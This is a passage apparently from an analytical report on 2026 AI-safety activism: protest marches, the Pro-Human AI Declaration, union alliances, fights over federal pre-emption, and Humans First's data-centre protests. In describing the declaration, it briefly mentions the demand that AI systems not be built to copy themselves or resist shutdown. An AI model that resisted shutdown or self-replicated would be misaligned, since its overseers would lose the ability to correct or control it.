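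One speaker, Mark Schlosberg, managing director of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, told the crowd, "People do not want AI." He called for a moratorium on the data centres that he said were driving advanced AI. The harms he listed included polluted waterways, lost jobs, hacking and a superintelligence that nobody wanted. Unlike most residents at local hearings, he gave a reason why someone who fears superintelligence might oppose data centres.

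His demand still fits awkwardly with a treaty, because an American moratorium would restrict building only in the United States. The marchers also wanted different things. Thomas White, a volunteer with Stop the AI Race, told Middlebrook that an international treaty would help people reach "the utopian future that we'd all like to hope for". Gregory John Ward, who coordinates PauseAI in the Bay Area, personally wanted companies to withdraw some already released models, which goes further than PauseAI's position.

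In March, Trazzi chose a demand that a few hundred people at a few companies, such as Anthropic, might be able to bring about from the inside. Only governments can sign a treaty with China, and they would need to see support from a much wider public. A treaty campaign therefore has more reason to share its stage with an organisation like Food & Water Watch.

### Attendance and the range of causes

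The march with the widest range of organisers drew the largest crowd, but broader marches did not always draw larger crowds. For comparison, the table includes an October rally at OpenAI's office that was part of Irreplaceable's national walkout. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke there and that protesters carried signs about water and "Big Tech".

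| Event in 2026 | Organisers | Main demand | Attendance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Saturday 28 February | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble, Mad Youth Organise | Company chiefs support a pause in principle | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| San Francisco, Saturday 21 March | Stop the AI Race | Each company pauses if all the others do | 200 | Understanding AI |
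| San Francisco, Saturday 11 July | Stop the AI Race | The same | "Hundreds", or "low hundreds" | Hunter, Sloan |
| San Francisco, Thursday 17 September | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| San Francisco, Tuesday 20 October | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development | About two dozen | KQED |
| San Francisco, Saturday 14 November | Stop the AI Race | A treaty between the US and China | More than 100 | Middlebrook |

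Attendance tracked the day of the week more closely than the range of causes. Every Saturday march drew at least 100 people, while both weekday events drew about two dozen, even though Irreplaceable had the broadest set of partners of any organiser in the table. Its supporters were also spread across rallies in about 50 cities and campuses that day.

Turnout at AI safety protests grew by similar proportions with and without partners from other causes. PauseAI's turnout in London rose from a few dozen people to about 300 when it shared a march. Turnout at American protests grew about eightfold in March, when Trazzi kept to one demand and organised without such a partner. Rising public worry about AI could explain much of both increases.

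Pull the Plug probably added people in London, though it is unclear how many. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that the group's protests have doubled in size roughly every seven months. At that rate, a protest of 50 people in the summer of 2025 would have grown to about 110 by the end of February. The review also says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share about 150. But one marcher, going by online sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would make PauseAI's share about 75. On either estimate, at least half the crowd came through PauseAI's partners, though some of those people might have come to a PauseAI march anyway. London is also an unusually good place for such a protest, because PauseAI has more members there than in any other city.

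The attendance counts are too rough to support finer comparisons. For the March event in San Francisco, Understanding AI reported 200 people and the organisers' sign-up page listed 189 as having gone, but *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) described "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began. Since reports of a single march vary this widely, the difference between 200 people in March and "more than 100" in November may not mean much.

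The July march is some evidence that causes other than everyday grievances can draw a crowd. In April, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technology workers was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people" to a protest. Three months later, hundreds came to a march whose one demand was about frontier models, though that is still very few people by the standards of mass politics.

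## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and joint letters with unions

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to get unions, churches, progressives and Trump supporters to agree on the wording of a joint statement. This required more agreement than the London march, which people could join without endorsing a shared text.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute invited about 90 political, religious, labour and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January. The guests included progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, Trump supporters, church leaders and union representatives. They didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. This secrecy may have helped, because guests who saw the list in advance could have come under pressure to stay away.

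According to the institute's press release, the participants drafted the text at several workshops and finished it after the New Orleans meeting (Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). The institute published it on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, called the movement behind it an "immune response" to companies racing to replace humans. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, a large sum for a safety charity but only 4% of what the industry's Leading the Future network was expected to spend on the midterms.

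### What the principles require

The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge (seven), avoiding concentration of power (six), protecting the human experience (seven), human agency and liberty (six), and the responsibility of AI companies (seven). The press release also gives the total as 33, but the newspaper Dawn incorrectly reported 34.

The declaration includes most of what the safety movement wanted. Its first theme repeats almost verbatim the institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. The declaration also says that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that companies must not design systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves without human involvement. Highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control would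 need an independent review before anyone developed them.

The declaration has less to offer workers. The word "jobs" appears once, in the preamble. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the institute's page about the meeting, says that the institute wrote this preamble and that the signatories agreed only to "the spirit" of the principles that follow. Two of the 33 principles bear on work. One is that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly", and the other is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. None of the 33 mentions unions, wages, layoffs or staff surveillance.

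The Pro-Human AI Declaration devotes one theme to concentrated power, worded so that people on the left and right could both accept it. The clause against monopolies says they "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", an objection a free-market conservative might make. Another clause rules out government bailouts for AI companies, and the clause on democratic support rejects decrees by governments as well as by corporations.

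The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not mention energy, water, housing or data centres, so a farmer from Howell Township could agree with every principle in it and find nothing about the local fight.

Some clauses are precise enough to become law with little rewriting. One would deny AI systems legal personhood. Others would require companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and to test before release whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Most of the precise clauses concern products already on sale, and several are about children.

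The clauses about money and power are vaguer. A socialist could read "shared broadly" as public ownership, while a conservative could read it as cheap services and rising pension funds. "Democratic support" for changes at work might mean a vote in Congress or a union contract. The text prohibits superintelligence by default, but it doesn't define the term or specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so two signatories could support bans on very different systems.

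At least one signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data, added a note that provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Declarations normally leave hard choices for later, which makes them easier to sign. But some of those choices will bring the principles into conflict. For example, a thorough review before development would be expensive, and large companies could afford it more easily than small ones, so it might strengthen the monopolies that the declaration opposes.

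### Who signed and who is missing

By May 2026 the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed more than 200 organisations. Many are tiny businesses or one-person projects, so the types of signatory matter more than the total.

Three labour bodies signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. The religious signatories included the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed as an individual. Family and child-safety groups such as the Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE! also signed, as did progressive or civic groups such as Public Citizen, Common Cause and Progressive Democrats of America. The AI safety groups that signed were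 PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The individual signatories are more surprising. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did the economists Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor.

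No building-trades union is on the list. NABTU, the electricians' IBEW and the plumbers and pipefitters are all missing, as the split among unions over data centres would suggest. But that split can't be the whole explanation, because National Nurses United and the Teamsters are missing too.

The large environmental organisations, including Food & Water Watch, Earthjustice, Friends of the Earth and the Sunrise Movement, did not sign either. A few small ones did, such as the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network. No tenants' union signed.

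The list does not show which of these groups the institute invited or which refused. But the text gave environmental groups little reason to sign. A clause against data centres might have attracted them, but it could have lost the AFL-CIO's technology arm, whose parent federation includes the electricians' union. The drafters may have left the subject out for that reason, or because the Future of Life Institute has never been much concerned with it.

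### Three other joint texts

A different alliance, of more than 90 organisations, had already launched the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025 to counter the plan that the Trump administration was about to publish. Its mission statement, published by the AI Now Institute, calls for "good, stable jobs", affordable clean energy, and protection of "the air we breathe and the water we drink". The plan's backers included the service workers' union SEIU, the racial justice group Color Of Change, Friends of the Earth, and Memphis Community Against Pollution, which represents people living near xAI's turbines. They left open the possibility that society should never use some AI technologies.

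None of the main AI safety organisations was a member, and the mission statement does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Some members, including Brian Merchant's newsletter and the Distributed AI Research Institute, would probably have been uncomfortable with either. The institute's founder, Timnit Gebru, has long criticised talk of AI wiping out humanity.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 had only one demand, a ban on superintelligence, and its signatories were individuals, with Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio among the first. Individual signatures are easier to collect, because a union president who signs for the whole union may have to defend the decision to its members. The Pro-Human AI Declaration was therefore a real advance for the safety movement. The teachers' and actors' unions endorsed a ban on superintelligence as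 organisations, even if the ban was one clause among 33.

In spring 2026 some safety groups supported labour in return. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led a letter urging Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. The letter covers discrimination, privacy, surveillance and workers' economic security. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), both of which lobby for AI safety rules, were among the 40 original signatories. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after the letter had gone to Congress.

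| Text | Signatories | Superintelligence | Jobs | Energy and water | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | More than 90 labour, civil rights, environmental and other groups | Not mentioned | Good, stable jobs | Both | Its launch statement attacked the attempt to block them |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Individuals | Ban until safe and publicly supported | Economic upheaval listed as a risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
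| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Organisations and individuals | The same ban | Shared prosperity, democratic support for changes to work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned directly |
| Letter to Congress, spring 2026 | 42 labour, civil rights and other groups | Not mentioned | The main subject | Not mentioned | Federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" |

A third of the letter's 42 signatories had also backed the People's AI Action Plan, so safety groups were now working with part of an alliance that had not included them ten months earlier. The teachers backed the Future of Life Institute's opposition to superintelligence, the institute backed workers' privacy, and neither lost anything by doing so. PauseAI and ControlAI did not sign the letter. No text in the table covers both superintelligence and the local effects of data centres.

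### Why federal pre-emption unites these groups

One demand in the letter, that Congress not pre-empt state laws on AI, mattered as much to safety groups as to unions. Unions want state laws on automated management, child-safety groups want laws on chatbots, and safety groups want rules for the most powerful models. Pre-emption would threaten all of these, and to prevent it the groups need only stop a bill, which is easier than passing one.

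The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* extends the argument to tenants and people living near data centres. It argues that AI gives bosses and landlords more power over workers and tenants, and that data centres make more of that AI possible, so communities need authority over both the data centres and the software. This is one of the few attempts to include housing in the alliance, though it concerns landlords' use of AI and would not lower rents in San Francisco.

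The first big fight was over a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. PolitiFact noted an exemption for laws that made AI easier to buy or use. Senators then proposed tying the ban to a $42 billion broadband grant programme. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the progressive advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, argues that the House version would also have prevented towns from restricting data centres. A court might have disagreed, because the quoted wording covers models and systems, not the buildings that house them.

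Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate to remove the ban, partly because they valued states' powers and partly to protect children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress could not block the states before passing its own protections, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress (2025). She later drafted a bill with limited pre-emption, which would override state laws only where they conflicted with it and would let states go further, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

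President Trump revived the push to pre-empt state AI laws in November 2025, demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed it, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, then gave up. In a press release quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, ARI credited this outcome to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. ARI belonged to the coalition, so it had reason to exaggerate the coalition's influence. But the Republican leader in the Senate also called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

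Trump responded in December with an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration still needed Congress, and in March 2026 it published a framework for Congress to enact. The 2025 budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Center for American Progress pointed out that an ordinary bill would need 60 votes, and therefore some Democrats.

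The case for national rules is reasonable, because without them a company that sells the same model everywhere would have to follow many different state laws, some of which might conflict. Jung (2026), writing from TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, accepts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-empting state laws will take bipartisan compromise. People who fear extinction from AI also have reason to prefer national rules, since the danger would not stop at state lines. They oppose pre-emption mainly because the early versions would have replaced state rules with almost nothing.

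### A compromise that could divide them

That changed on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws on the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The blocked laws would include a Californian one that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also create federal measures against catastrophic risks.

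Most of the alliance stayed together. Besides the letter from more than 130 groups that month, ARI released one from over 200 state lawmakers of both parties in 42 states. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) covered the lawmakers' letter and quoted Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" because faulty AI could unfairly deprive people of jobs, homes or medical care.

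Her complaint differed from the safety groups'. The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". That could be a good trade for someone mainly worried about powerful models, since a strong federal rule would be worth more than several state ones. A civil rights group would gain much less, because the draft contained little of what such groups wanted. Supporting it would mean giving up a united front for a law that mainly served other groups' aims.

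In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would require developers to have safety frameworks and bring in independent evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* called this progress but objected that the bill still pre-empted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group had helped lead the opposition in June, so even its qualified approval suggests where the alliance might split.

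Congress did not force the choice before the elections. In late September, News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported that only one AI-related measure, a fairly weak one on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the vote.

### The permitting bill of November 2026

The next big fight in Congress was over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and other energy projects. Its sponsors' summary includes nothing that would stop states from regulating AI, although the bill is easy to confuse with pre-emption because both involve Washington, technology companies and complaints about lost local control.

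Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September. The bill would make it harder to revoke permits for approved projects and would require data centres to pay for all the transmission lines they need, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The payment requirement would keep the cost of those lines off household bills. The bill would not directly lower the price of generating capacity, though faster approval of power plants might do so in time.

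Environmental groups objected to the rest of the bill, which would limit court challenges and weaken laws that protect clean water and endangered species. After the midterms, in which anger about data centres helped Democrats, campaigners planned a protest for 6 November outside the home of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. They called the bill a "dirty data center deal", according to Common Dreams' *No Blank Checks for Big Tech* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project said the bill would lead to more gas-fired power plants for data centres. Oregon's two Democratic senators held up the final vote while they sought amendments, including a ban on data centres on public land.

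They failed. Twenty-one Democrats helped the bill past a procedural vote (Johnson, *21 Dem Senators Join GOP to Move Forward Bill*, 2026), and the Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. Fifteen Democrats, including Schumer, voted to pass it (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). Josh Hawley, who had fought pre-emption, was one of two Republicans to vote against it.

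Opponents of pre-emption had no reason to stay united on this bill. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic sponsor known for his speeches on climate change, expects it to create more than 100,000 jobs, most of them unionised, and to save Americans over $10 billion a year on electricity (Whitehouse 2026, *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act*). Those are a sponsor's forecasts, but construction unions have an interest in the work. Environmentalists disagreed about the bill, and Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Ask your senators* (2026) urged members to support it. Critics' last chance to stop it in Congress was the House, which had passed a narrower version in 2025. Heatmap News' *The Permitting Bill’s Next Battleground* (2026) predicted another test there.

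## Humans First and the national data-centre protest

Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could both sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration because signing did not require them to work together. Humans First was more ambitious, because its founders wanted Trump supporters and progressives to build a mass movement on AI safety inside one organisation. The attempt lasted about two months. The conservative group that came out of it later co-ordinated 142 protests in one day, but these were about data centres, and extinction had become a minor part of the group's message.

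### A podcast correspondent and a safety charity

Joe Allen rigged concert stages before he became a technology writer and a correspondent on *War Room*, Bannon's podcast. His main target is transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition. He thinks this belief is common among the people driving the AI boom and should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First", according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Allen does not expect disaster as the safety movement does, and he calls its members "doomers". But he thought their warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to start a movement.

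In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Allen says they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated an organisation in California that became Humans First. The Center lent it money. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organisers, said in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center had incubated the group and that the loan would be repaid from donations.

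The plan was to have a left wing and a right wing under one non-partisan name. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led the left. To find someone for the right, staff at the Center asked Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, for suggestions. Steinhauser had once organised for the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that began in 2009, and he recommended Amy Kremer, another veteran of the movement.

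Kremer had organised some of the Tea Party's earliest protests and led its national bus tours, then founded several groups to support Trump. She helped get the permit for the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, though she did not take part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her ability to get ordinary people to turn up, an ability the safety movement lacked.

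Humans First held at least nine town-hall meetings in March, beginning with four in Florida. Kremer led supporters to the office of the speaker of Florida's House of Representatives, who was refusing to hold a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. The bill would require children to have a parent's permission to open accounts with companion chatbots.

The New York meeting that month, in a church hall in Manhattan, attracted a different crowd. Spitfire News reported that more than 50 people attended and that they seemed to lean liberal, while NBC News put the number at nearly 75. All three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising, and Allen sat in a back corner. They asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of 11 companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic, and from those companies' biggest investors. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass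 surveillance worried them. At the launch, the organisers also warned that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

### Why it split by party

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint organisation had been a great idea in theory but "it just wasn't going to work" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). She said the left and right used different words and organised in completely different ways.

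She also told Transformer that a formal tie would put her supporters' trust at risk, since they had voted for Trump and McCoy's supporters had wanted Harris. She argued that a leader can't get anything done once her own people stop trusting her. Neither this reason nor her first was a disagreement about AI.

The group was also under attack from people close to Trump. Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, shared an essay online that accused Humans First of being a front. His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". In Transformer's view, such criticism played a significant part in the April change, because Trump listened to the critics and tends to distrust groups friendly with Democrats. Kremer and others involved describe the split as a practical decision. Both explanations can be true, since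 a group that hoped to change Trump's mind had a reason to part with its Democrats even if everyone got on.

Allen left over the split. He conceded that non-partisanship might be a "pipe dream" but said he was willing to pursue it anyway. McCoy, who favours broad coalitions, helped to set up a separate organisation for progressives, then left too. By August that organisation had advertised for an executive director but had not announced one. If it starts work, the two groups may operate much as the two wings did, but without a shared name. Meanwhile, the conservatives had hired six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns or his first administration, and nobody was doing the equivalent work for progressives under the Humans First plan.

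### The accusation of hidden sponsorship

The essay Sacks shared was The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. In politics, "astroturf" means a campaign that is falsely presented as coming from ordinary people. Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built Humans First to win support for AI regulation from conservatives who would have rejected it if they had known who was behind it. Zhang and Agarwal worked for the Center for AI Safety, but the Humans First website did not mention them. The Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel also saw Allen's presence at the New Orleans meeting that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration as part of a plan.

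He was right about who set up the group. Organisers confirmed the Center's role to reporters who asked, though in the same week that the essay was circulating. His claim that the group was a "censorship vehicle" is much less well supported. He gave no example of Humans First trying to restrict speech, and relied on a prediction about who would enforce safety rules.

Humans First's funding is only partly known. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The Center then lent money to Humans First. Kremer said in August that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not reveal its size. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders.

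Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. Nothing in the public record contradicts her on direct donations. But the separation was at best very recent, since the Center's staff had incorporated the group only in January and Kremer was campaigning for it in Florida by early March. Humans First also owes the Center money, so it is not fully independent. The Center denied that effective altruists had used it to plant conservatives in the group, and wrote that the less influence effective altruists had on AI safety, the better.

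The conduct of Humans First suggests that neither the Center nor its donors controlled what it did. The group asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from Anthropic, a company Moskovitz had invested in. Kremer said she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months before. The group also said little about extinction, even if the Center had wanted a conservative voice on the subject. The fair complaint, which is narrower than Schachtel's, is that people who came to a town hall or gave money should have been able to learn from the website that a safety charity had created the group.

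Later attacks from the right were weaker. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* reported that the group used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes, citing the group's privacy policy. The group had a left wing until April, so this is unsurprising, though awkward for a conservative group. Berrien also described the left-wing organisers in NBC News' March report as though they were still in charge, and treated the group's "non-partisan" label as a retreat from "America First", although it was the earlier of the two. One Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of the group's protesters were AI-generated.

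Becoming openly conservative did not end the hostility. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the industry's Leading the Future network, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. Several critics had interests of their own. Leamer's network exists to elect politicians friendly to the industry, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Musk owned an AI company.

### A letter to Trump, then data centres

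The conservative group's first big campaign was about AI itself. In May 2026 it sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon and around three dozen church leaders. Google, Microsoft, xAI and others had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The signatories wanted to go further than these agreements. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon said in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Even officials who supported testing had backed away from giving the government power to approve models.

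The letter's demand was close to what the safety movement wanted. The dangers it named included attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure, and threats to biosecurity, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. But the demand was milder than PauseAI's, because it covered a model's release and not its training. A company could have built a dangerous system and used it internally before any official looked at it.

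A month later Humans First turned to data centres. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, Kremer called data centres the top issue angering the conservative base and announced a national day of protest for 18 July. The group had by then planned 13 rallies in five states. Anyone could join, but the main aim was to mobilise conservatives. The rallies' website listed concerns about secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise, most of which had also come up at the meetings in Howell Township.

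In *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, a June preview of its data-centre website, Humans First wrote, "We do not support a national data center moratorium." The group called itself "pro-innovation" and defended people's right to protect "their community and their state". This position conflicted with the federal ban Bernie Sanders was proposing. It also allowed Kremer to attack technology companies without asking conservatives to support a new federal prohibition or oppose everything Trump was doing for the industry.

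In July, Kremer and some other organisers went further, telling Reuters (*Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states*, 2026) that they did not support measures like New York's moratorium either. This is hard to reconcile with the website, because a state that pauses permits to protect its rivers and electricity bills is surely using the right the group said it was defending.

### The protests of 18 July

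Reuters counted 142 protests in 42 states, the first national effort of its kind. Other totals are lower because they are based on plans made before the day of the protests. KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*, an earlier version of the Reuters report, gives a total of 125 locations. Texas had the most protests, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight.

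The organisers asked for openness in how officials approve data centres, protection of natural resources and health, community benefits, and a way to hold developers to their promises. The benefits included well-paid union jobs, which the building trades would have liked. None of these demands would have required a company to change how it trains or tests its models.

Nobody produced a national attendance figure. Local organisers told Reuters that turnout was lower than they expected in Atlanta and some rural areas, while the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, said it was "thrilled". Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, each drew about a dozen people, Kenilworth, New Jersey, drew more than 30, and California's Imperial County drew around 50 in temperatures above 100°F. *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank critical of the protests,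 reports that its observer saw 12 to 15 people at the peak in Charles Town, West Virginia. Those five crowds averaged about 24 people. If they were typical, which is a big assumption, a little over 3,000 people protested across the country. That would be about ten times the size of the biggest AI safety march, though spread across many small gatherings.

The people who came were more politically mixed than the organisers. Ivan DelSol, who helped lead the Imperial County protest, leans left and objected to a project that could take 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River. Eva Cardona, who organised the protest in Tyler, called herself a "political nomad" and had never been an activist. She was one of the few people Reuters quoted who gave AI itself as a reason, saying its rapid, unregulated growth alarmed her.

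In Charles Town, one demonstrator chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate. The Lexington Institute's observer saw this as support for his view that no evidence showed Humans First was a conservative organisation. But it is better evidence of the protesters' politics than of the leadership's, and the group's staff by then included several veterans of Trump's campaigns.

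Some protesters also wanted much more than Humans First did. Hernando County, Florida, had already approved a one-year moratorium on data-centre applications, but the local group protesting there wanted a permanent ban (Weisberger, 2026, *The newest bipartisan issue*).

### Kenilworth

CoreWeave planned a data centre in Kenilworth, a blue-collar borough in northern New Jersey. Residents had been fighting data centres at council meetings and small demonstrations, and one of them, Renee Spaziani, helped organise the protest there after twice seeing an advertisement on Facebook. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for one, though the group had posted about the protest day on social media and invited local campaigns to sign up.

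Spaziani did not know who Kremer was until a journalist told her that day that Kremer, the chair of the organisation behind the protest, had helped to organise the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. Some progressives who were thinking of coming had emailed her beforehand, worried that Humans First stood for things they opposed, such as white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. She dismissed their concern because she belongs to neither the left nor the right.

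The protesters who talked to Transformer's reporter seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name and those emails. They included Democrats, Republicans and people annoyed with both parties. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* includes a *New York Post* writer's remark that the crowd looked like "mostly lefties", though the magazine's own reporter wasn't so sure. The protesters chanted "We want water, not AI!" in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, then marched through flooded streets towards the CoreWeave site.

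The residents had a local dispute before Humans First existed and used its day of protest to get attention for it. They were not paid performers or a donor's invention, as the word "astroturf" would suggest, nor were they the conservative uprising that Kremer had advertised. They got the attention they wanted, as at least three national publications sent writers to a borough they would otherwise have had little reason to visit. Humans First added another site to its map without having to organise the residents itself.

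The arrangement depended on neither side asking much about the other. It would be harder to repeat if local organisers looked up the group first, and progressives who felt misled might stay away next time. It also did little for the Center for AI Safety's original purpose, because residents who know only an organisation's name are unlikely to learn its views on advanced AI.

### The bus tour and the midterms

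In September, Kremer returned to a Tea Party method, the bus tour, with "Data Center Revolt". The tour began in Texas on 12 September and reached its 29th stop on 30 September in Brigham City, Utah, near the huge project that residents of Box Elder County were fighting. There her colleague Kylie Kremer described the crowd's story as one of hope, pointing to residents elsewhere who had gone to court or voted out their county commissioners. Yet she also said that the group opposed neither AI nor technology and was "not even anti-data center", according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. She complained that companies were forcing data centres on towns without asking residents.

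Paul Palandjian, chief executive of O'Leary Digital, the company behind the Box Elder project, replied that public opinion mattered and pointed to parts of the proposal meant to address some of the objections. He also said that misinformation had led to threats of violence against ranchers, landowners and county commissioners. A developer can accept a demand for consultation more easily than a ban, which may make consultation more achievable, but the data centre could still go ahead.

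The bus tour ran through states that were important in the midterm elections. Amy Kremer is a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates caught between Trump's support for the industry and voters' anger. Weisberger reported in July that Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida with more than $5 million of support from a pro-AI political fund, was already losing Republican voters over data centres. It is therefore hard to say how many votes, if any, the tour changed. Kremer's presence may have mattered most by showing loyal Republicans that they could oppose a data centre without turning against Trump.

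### What remained of AI safety

Humans First never dropped AI safety altogether. When Kremer announced the July protests, she attacked both the data centres and the "dangerous AI systems being built" inside them. The preview of the data-centre website also told readers that companies were training risky systems in facilities their communities had not agreed to host. It listed seven risks of AI, beginning with mass surveillance, followed by job loss, danger to children, danger to "our values", economic disruption and national security, and ending with existential risk.

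A list isn't always in order of importance, and organisers have good reason not to start with extinction when they want to reach a farmer worried about his well. Kremer also joined for more immediate reasons than extinction. She told the Washington Examiner that she had been moved by stories of chatbots manipulating children and of adults who got help from AI to commit crimes or kill themselves. On the bus tour, Cathy Latham, the group's Texas director, said that worry about AI had brought her to the cause, but in Brigham City she talked mainly about giving the public a say.

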